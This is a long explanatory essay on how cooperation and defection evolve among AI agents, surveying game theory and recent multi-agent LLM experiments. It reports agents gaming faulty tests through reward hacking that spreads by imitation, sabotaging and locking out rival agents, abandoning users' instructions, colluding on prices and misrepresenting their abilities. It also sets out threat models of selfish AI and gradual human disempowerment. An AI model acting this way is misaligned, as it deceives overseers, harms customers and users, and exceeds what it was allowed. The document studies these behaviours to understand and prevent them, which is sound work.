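Agents can come to cooperate or defect without foresight if successful types spread. For example, users may switch to assistants that get better results, and developers may copy their rivals' best designs. The standard model of this process is replicator dynamics, in which a type becomes more common if it earns more than the population average and rarer if it earns less.

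Suppose a share x of the population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random for a single round. A cooperator earns 2 when it meets another cooperator and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2x. A defector earns 3 when it meets a cooperator and 1 otherwise, so it averages 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. Defectors always average 1 point more, so if each type multiplies in proportion to its payoff, the cooperators die out. A population that starts with 90% cooperators has fewer than 2% after eight generations. Selection favours the type with the higher payoff in every generation, but both types earn less as cooperators become rarer, and the average payoff, 1 + x, falls from 1.9 to almost 1.

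Repetition can change the result. Suppose grim-trigger players compete with permanent defectors and d is 0.9. Two grim-trigger players earn 20 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 12 and the grim-trigger player earns 9. Grim-trigger players do better on average once they make up more than one-ninth of the population, but below that share they die out. Reciprocal cooperation therefore has to be common enough before selection can spread it.

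Higher stakes can reduce cooperation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) simulates small populations in which agents imitate others, with some randomness. When the stakes were tiny, four standard strategies coexisted almost by chance. As the stakes rose, payoffs had more influence on whom agents imitated, and unconditional defectors took over nearly the whole population.

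### Kinship, copies and groups

Cooperators can also survive if they mostly meet each other. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Cooperators now average 2r + (1 − r)2x, while defectors average r + (1 − r)(1 + 2x). The difference is 2r − 1, so cooperators do better whenever r exceeds 1/2, however rare they are.

A version of this condition is Hamilton's rule in biology, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours helping a relative when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost, so here relatedness must exceed 1/2. Exact copies of an AI agent have a relatedness of 1, so they are far better candidates for this kind of cooperation than human siblings. But an agent must recognise its copies, and a hostile agent could imitate the signal they use to recognise each other.

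Group selection works through the same clustering. For example, one of two equally large groups might have 90% cooperators and the other 10%. Within each group, defectors earn 1 point more than cooperators. Across both groups, however, cooperators average 1.64 points and defectors 1.36, because most cooperators are in the group with higher payoffs. Defectors' share grows within every existing group, so this advantage lasts only if new groups keep forming.

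This kind of selection favours loyalty to one's own group. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of chimpanzees, which regularly help members of their own troop and attack other troops without mercy.

### Large-scale cooperation among people

Human cooperation extends well beyond families. In a 2011 comparison of 32 foraging societies, Kim Hill and colleagues found that most people living in the same band were not genetic relatives. Researchers disagree about what sustains cooperation in larger groups.

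Some researchers explain cooperation by evolved dispositions. In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported that students in a public goods game paid to fine free riders they would never meet again, and that contributions rose when fines were available. Fehr and others called this disposition strong reciprocity. Some supporters of the idea think the disposition spread because groups whose members had it outcompeted groups whose members did not.

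Critics reply that such dispositions evolved in small groups where people met repeatedly and news travelled, so they may misfire in an anonymous laboratory. The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that there is little evidence that individuals in small societies punish free riders at a loss to themselves. People there rely more on gossip, ostracism and punishments that the community has agreed on. When Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran a similar game in 16 cities, participants in some cities often fined the most generous contributors.

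The Turkana, herders in East Africa without a central government, offer evidence from outside the laboratory. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd reported in 2011 that several hundred warriors, most of them neither kin nor regular companions, may join a single raid. Their communities punish deserters and cowards with fines and beatings. Cooperation on this scale evidently does not need a state, but the Turkana enforce it rather than relying on good dispositions alone.

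### The argument that competition selects for selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection will also shape AI systems. Selection requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three if developers build several kinds and base new versions on old ones, and users prefer some to others.

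Hendrycks expects the agents that spread to be selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own design at others' expense, whatever they intend. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the rival's agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to win business.

Hendrycks argues that cooperation among AI agents might not help people. Reciprocity with humans benefits AI agents only while humans have something to offer. AI agents are also much more closely related to one another than to humans, and a group of only AIs would outcompete a group that included humans if the humans contributed nothing.

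The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits selection will favour. Dog breeding meets those conditions, yet breeders have produced docile animals by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. The objection that an agent might hide its selfishness from developers presupposes the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed lethal ones on purpose. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which reproduced and competed without human control would be dangerous.

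The remaining dispute is largely about how near that situation is. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry accepts the distinction but argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting. They also doubt that breeder scenarios are safe, because testing a complex system's behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

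Their remedy is highly centralised. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, they want complete human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators first need a way to measure whether a system has become evolvable enough to justify such controls.

An experiment shows how people who breed AI agents can get traits they did not ask for. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents a series of arithmetic problems. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. New agents, with altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions, replaced those that went bankrupt. The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and received no feedback.

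In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, agents earned the same for any answer but paid for every token, or fragment of text, they produced. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% as instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread and agents stopped showing their working. When the researchers replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, so random changes to the instructions do not explain the fall.

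A real customer would probably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, so the result applies best to work that nobody checks. It still weakens the analogy with dog breeding, because controlling what gets rewarded is not enough to control what evolves. Pilgrim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

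### Gradual disempowerment

Competition could cause people to lose control even if no AI system became selfish. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. A company that keeps human staff may lose to one that does not, and a government may replace people with AI for fear of falling behind its rivals. Each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it while people's collective influence shrinks, so the process has the structure of a social dilemma.

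The scenario requires the trend to continue, but not a hostile AI or a sudden leap in capability. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. People who are losing jobs and income can still vote, strike and regulate, and could use AI advisers to defend their interests. It is uncertain whether they would act in time, since any country that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination as well as regulation.

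### Evolving populations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early test of whether language-model agents evolve cooperation. Twelve agents played 12 rounds in which a donor could give up some of its resources and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but donors could see what the recipient had last given, and what its earlier partners had given before that. The richest half survived each generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

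In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, cooperation grew over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, while GPT-4o agents became less generous and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. Cooperation grew in only three of Claude's five runs. First-generation donations averaged at least 50% in those three runs and 44% and 47% in the other two, which fits the idea that reciprocity needs some initial cooperation to develop. Letting donors spend their own resources to destroy a recipient's helped the Claude agents but hurt the Gemini agents, which punished in 14% of encounters. These models are now old, and Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that Claude tended to write more generous strategies each generation regardless of what selection favoured.

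Cooperation still has some advantage among newer models when agents meet in pairs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 12 then evolved until one attitude took over. With equal numbers at the start, each attitude would win a third of runs by chance, but aggression won only 2% to 27%, depending on the model and the prompt.

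This advantage largely disappeared in harsher conditions. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves went wrong, aggression won in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Having Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticise and rewrite its strategies also helped the aggressive ones, raising their earnings from 61% to 91% of what the cooperative ones earned.

Developers' choices also seem to matter. Zúñiga Bolívar found Google's models more aggressive than OpenAI's. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found the same in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using tournaments in which the chance of a game ending after each round ranged from 10% to 75%.

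Larger groups produced much worse results. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants followed selfish or collective strategies. Recent small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote these strategies. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who were doing better. The agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not reward or punish specific agents.

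In a public goods game that doubled all contributions, a population playing in groups of four settled at a total payoff 65% of the way from the worst possible to the best. In groups of 64, the payoff reached only 4% of the way, and 89% of users had chosen selfish strategies. When the agents harvested a shared resource that could run out, the payoff fell from 91% of the way in the small groups to 15% in the large ones.

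Willis and colleagues think that group selection probably explains why small groups did better. If half the population cooperates and groups are randomly formed, a cooperator in a group of four has three other cooperators with it one time in eight, while a group of 64 is almost never made up entirely of cooperators. A contributor in the public goods game also gets back half of its contribution when the group has four members, but only about 3% when it has 64.

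These simulations leave out switching costs and assume that users choose assistants by payoff alone, so they do not predict how quickly real users would switch to selfish assistants. Willis and colleagues still conclude that large deployments will need reputations, communication channels or limits on what agents can do. Results from CoopEval, a benchmark for cooperation among language-model agents, also suggest this, because selection raised cooperation only when a mechanism to support cooperation was in place.

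## How current agents behave with no authority over them

The agents in the evolutionary simulations mostly chose between cooperating and defecting. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which groups of Claude agents worked on more open-ended tasks, usually with nobody in charge. Some groups did useful work together, while others fought or colluded.

### Conflict over a shared codebase

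In the experiment where three copies of a model had to translate the same program into different languages, none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the task on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran it 120 times for each model, with each run lasting four hours.

The sabotage began quickly with every model, and the runs ended in one of four ways:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
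- by passivity, when all but one agent refused to go on
- by truce, when all the agents agreed on a way to stop
- without a settlement

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two of the older models, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

Mythos 5's 98% truce rate supports the view that capable agents can make peace by themselves. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left notes apologising, repaired the damage and asked a human to intervene.

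But the truce rate describes only how the conflicts ended. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Agents that ask a human to decide are also appealing to an authority. Because all three agents ran on the same model, the result does not show whether Mythos 5 could make peace with another developer's agent.

Only one version of the program could replace the original, so some agents had to lose the dispute. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents decided which ones would lose by holding a contest to see which version performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

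### Why ability did not bring restraint

More capable models were not reliably more restrained. Anthropic found that Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before resolving the conflict, and that capable agents can use force more quickly. An agent is capable partly because it gets past obstacles without help, but the same persistence makes the conflict worse if it sees another agent's work as an obstacle.

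Anthropic suspects that an agent's restraint depends on whether it considers the other agents' goals and likely reactions, and whether it recognises when to stop and ask. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals, and they escalated the most.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) also found that agents able to help one another were not always willing to. In its experiment, ten agents running on the same model each held information that the others needed to finish their tasks. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and each was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with performance.

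To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%, because its agents withheld information or sent it late. A small bonus for sharing improved results for models with this problem. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that agents can fail to cooperate even when they have nothing to gain by defecting and their instructions tell them to help.

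### Group work with and without a chief

The search for security flaws by 45 agents with a shared forum went much better. Anthropic compared this group with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code. Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group processed about four times as many tokens but still found roughly three times as many flaws per token.

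Most of that advantage came from where the agents looked. About half of the group's finds were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents had to search. Within those parts, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. They found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common. The group's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, but the comparison does not separate the benefit of talking to one another from the benefit of choosing where to search.

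Agents looking for flaws hardly depend on one another's work. To test a task where they do, Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. Some groups could form any teams they liked, some were told which teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned work to the others. All the games were bad, and having a chief executive made little difference. This is only weak evidence against central coordination, because the other agents were told to obey the chief executive but it had no power to enforce its decisions.

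The choice of model mattered more. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes into the finished code.

### Many agents making the same choice

Copies of a model tend to act alike in the same situation. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of the code the same name. That did little harm, but the same tendency caused serious trouble when agents shared a limited resource.

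In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon sent requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is a social dilemma, since an agent that sent requests less often would have lost its place to the others.

Communication did not always help. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to one another settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

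Groups of agents can also agree too early. In one test, the facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong decision, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't. The group could find the right answer only if its members shared those facts and took one another seriously. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. This favours central decision-making, but only where one agent can obtain all the facts. Voting is not a simple remedy, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

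### Conventions without a leader

Agents without an authority do better when their interests agree. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a game like the one with two drivers choosing a side of the road. Agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and the instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

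The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 did so too. Agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and usually switched to their partner's letter after failing to match, so whichever letter gained a lead tended to spread.

All the letters were equally good, so each should have won about equally often. Some won much more often than others, even in groups whose members showed no preference on their first move. The researchers traced how this happened in a version of the game with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, chose M first 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. But they reacted differently to failure with each letter:

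- An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time.
- An agent that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q next only 45% of the time.

As agents gained experience, these differences led the whole group to favour M. Testing only each agent's first move would have missed this preference.

A follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), found that interaction can also strengthen or reverse the preferences agents start with. Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between the words "White" and "African", the smallest groups shown settled on "African" 63% of the time and the largest always did. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for opinions in groups of 20 to 500, where the majority's influence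 generally stayed the same or increased with group size.

A stubborn minority can overturn an established convention. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments, the share of the group needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was the convention. Any shared letter earned the same reward, so the agents' only reason to resist the change was their past experience. The experiments therefore show that agents can agree on a convention without a leader, but not that they will keep to one when they could gain by breaking it.

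### High prices without an agreement

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) compares these conventions with prices. People authorise their own agents to make deals, and across thousands of these deals certain prices and terms become standard without anyone authorising them.

Sellers in Anthropic's pricing game all paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, one agent warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had agreed on minimum prices. In another version, they matched prices through the public listings board without such an agreement.

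Much simpler programs can also learn to keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, which learns by trial and error. Each program estimated how much profit each price would eventually bring, given the prices in the previous period. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tried another at random. It then updated its estimates based on the result. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

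The researchers measured collusion as follows:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what sellers earn in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and monopoly profit is what they earn if they set prices as a single company would. A gain of 0 therefore means full competition, and a gain of 1 means perfect collusion. In markets with two sellers, the average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9.

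To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. This punishment made the initial cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The response resembles tit for tat more than the grim trigger, because cooperation resumes. When the programs could not remember past prices or gave little weight to future profits, most of the collusion disappeared. These results suggest the programs had learned to sustain cooperation through repeated dealings, at their customers' expense.

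The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, which is one reason to doubt that the same would happen in real markets. Language models don't need that long. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

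Small changes to the prompt affected how high prices went. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when it mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. When the researchers replaced some agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, those agents set substantially higher prices, which suggests that concern about a price war was one cause of the high prices. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

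Most of this research used identical sellers, which may predict one another more easily. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether mixing models from different companies prevents collusion. In its market of four sellers, each earned about 0.08 per period at competitive prices and 0.20 at the monopoly price. A seller that undercut three others charging the monopoly price could earn 0.34, so the incentive to defect was strong.

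Markets of four Claude sellers had an average profit gain of 0.79, Gemini markets 0.72 and DeepSeek markets 0.24. GPT markets had no gain, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive overall than single-model markets. Those that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of their members. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Mixing models is therefore not a dependable safeguard against collusion. In mixed markets, Claude and DeepSeek earned more than Gemini by charging slightly less and taking some of its customers.

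These simulations leave out much of a real market, such as new competitors and customers who complain. But the rise in margins at German petrol stations fits the same pattern. Lee notes that in two-station markets, margins rose only after both stations had adopted pricing software. This is hard to deal with under competition law, which usually targets explicit agreements. In another simulated market Lee describes, banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

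Agents can also disadvantage the people they represent without those people noticing. Baronchelli describes a week-long market in which Claude agents traded goods for 69 Anthropic employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and $38 when a weaker one did. People with the weaker agent rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger agent did, since they could not see what the stronger agent would have got for them.

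### Cheating that spreads among agents

Agents can learn bad behaviour from one another as well as useful conventions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the designs and predictions fixed in advance. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could be honest and either submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could break its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test. This kind of cheating, which exploits a flaw in the grading, is known as reward hacking.

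When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat shows agents how to cheat and suggests that the system permits it, and Vaid found evidence that each matters. When lone agents had no cheat to copy but were told in one sentence that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, which suggests that seeing a method that works is enough to make many of them cheat.

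Detecting cheating offered only limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it.

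Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid controlled only one cheater in each network, so this gap alone does not prove that agents copied their neighbours. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence of copying. When honest agents posted warnings in the networks, cheating reached only 12%.

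It is less clear how far the habit of cheating persists. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem.

Agents coordinated effectively but without authorisation in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that investigators found no agent that had alerted OpenAI.

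### Differences between models and generations

Fourteen of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and other models did not all behave the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cooperation varies just as widely in standard games. Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in how well they coordinated when their interests agreed.

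Newer models were not consistently more cooperative. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Upgrading a company's agents could therefore change how often they cooperate.

A model's overall cooperation rate can also hide how it behaves when nobody can punish it for defecting. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then always defected in round ten, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

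Training decisions can cause such changes. Anderson reports that some Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When it removed that training for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

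## Contracts and mediators

Training affects how often an agent cooperates, but a company can train only its own agents. It may still be able to change the game they play with other agents. A contract changes the payoffs, while a mediator gives agents the additional option of delegating their decision to a third party. Neither requires the agents to reason alike, interact again or care about each other.

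### How a contract changes the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose A and B agree before a single round that a player who defects while the other cooperates will pay the other 1.5 points. The payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation now strictly dominates defection. The contract only transfers points from a lone defector to its partner, so the two still have 3 between them, and it transfers nothing if both cooperate. Any transfer above 1 point would work, because a player never gains more than 1 point by defecting.

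The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, rational people whose actions affect one another should be able to bargain to an efficient outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains 2 points when B cooperates and B loses only 1, so both gain if A pays B between 1 and 2 points to cooperate.

The bargaining can go wrong when both players make offers, as Jackson and Wilkie (2005) showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. In their model, each player announces binding payments before the game, and the other cannot refuse them. In one example, two people can contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4.

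Suppose A promises to pay B a large sum if A itself contributes. This commits A to not contributing, and A can then get B to contribute alone by offering slightly more than 1. A ends up with almost 3 and B with almost nothing. B could try the same trick on A. Their payoffs total at most 4, so they can't both get almost 3, and no equilibrium has both of them contributing. This holds even though both know everything about the game and their promises are free and fully binding. With the payoffs of the running example, the trick would leave A with slightly less than 2, so whether this danger arises depends on the game.

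One remedy is to let a contract take effect only if both players accept it. Each player then compares the 2 points it expects under the contract with the 1 point it expects from mutual defection.

### How a mediator changes it

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of mediators in a 2009 paper. A mediator announces its rule in advance, and each player then decides whether to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

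| | B delegates | B defects | B cooperates without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A defects | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A cooperates without delegating | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the mediator is honest, delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. A can therefore delegate safely without knowing anything about B. The mediator achieves much the same result as Tennenholtz's programs that cooperate only with their own copies, but the players don't need to read each other's code.

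A third party that only gives advice would not be enough, because a player advised to cooperate still gains a point by defecting.

### What the theory guarantees

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines known results to prove the same guarantee for contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers, then under each mechanism the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in an equilibrium where nobody gains by changing course at any stage. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round.

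The proof uses strategies like the grim trigger. For a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma, each player does the following:

1. It proposes the mediator described above.
2. It votes for that mediator and no other.
3. It delegates if that mediator wins the vote.
4. Otherwise, it defects.

If B follows this strategy, A gets 2 by following it too and at most 1 by doing anything else.

The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. If B will reject every contract and defect, A gains nothing by accepting one, and vice versa. Universal defection is therefore still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. Experiments are needed to test whether agents reach the better equilibrium.

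### The CoopEval experiments

Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play one another in every combination, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points.

They played four dilemmas. Two were the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used throughout, and a public goods game for three players. In the third, a trust game, one player could invest with another, who could keep the returns. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each had a reason to undercut the other until both charged the lowest price.

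Agents had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator, depending on the mechanism, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and each agent decided whether to accept the contract, or whether to delegate to the mediator. With repetition, agents kept the same partners, had an 80% chance of another round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, they changed partners every round. One version of reputation showed each agent its partner's recent record, and a fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners.

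The researchers scaled all payoffs so that universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. They also used 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics to test what would happen if users moved to the models that earned higher payoffs.

| Mechanism | Mean payoff with equal shares of each model | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
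| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Repetition did nearly as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, better in the trust game, and worse in the other two games. In the public goods game, repetition got agents only a third of the way to the payoff for universal cooperation, while contracts got them almost nine-tenths of the way. One likely reason is that an agent with two partners cannot punish one of them without also hurting the other.

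Contracts worked better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". Not every agent had to be good at designing mechanisms, because the group often needed only one good proposal. In most of the games, at least one proposal had every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

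Contracts also let some agents take more than an equal share. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if every agent had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, though its results varied widely between games. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude could be too generous towards models that sometimes defected.

Reputation did badly partly because agents struggled to interpret the records. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, and fuller records made things worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that the experiment compared particular versions of each mechanism. For example, the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging one another's records, and reputation might do better if they had one.

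Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out under selection because other models exploited it, and payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably with one another earned the most and spread, so payoffs rose to about 1. The result for repetition is good evidence for decentralised coordination, since repetition requires no outside enforcer. But the test selected only among six existing models and could not produce a new model designed to exploit them.

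### A market with hostile traders

The ranking of contracts changed in a later experiment. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market in which 18 agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent could respond to an offer by taking the goods and delivering nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 hostile traders that always cheated.

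Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points when they could delegate trades to a mediator and 1,209 when they could only talk. With contracts they earned 1,130, less than with no mechanism. Each contract covered a single trade, and the agents had to propose, review and sign it before trading. They made 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of twice the value of a traded unit.

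Coase's argument assumes that bargaining costs nothing, but here bargaining was costly enough to make contracts harmful. The agents in CoopEval had to agree only once, on a contract for the whole game.

A simulated court did even worse, with honest agents earning only 852 points. Victims seldom filed complaints because they had to pay a fee to file and a fine if the complaint failed.

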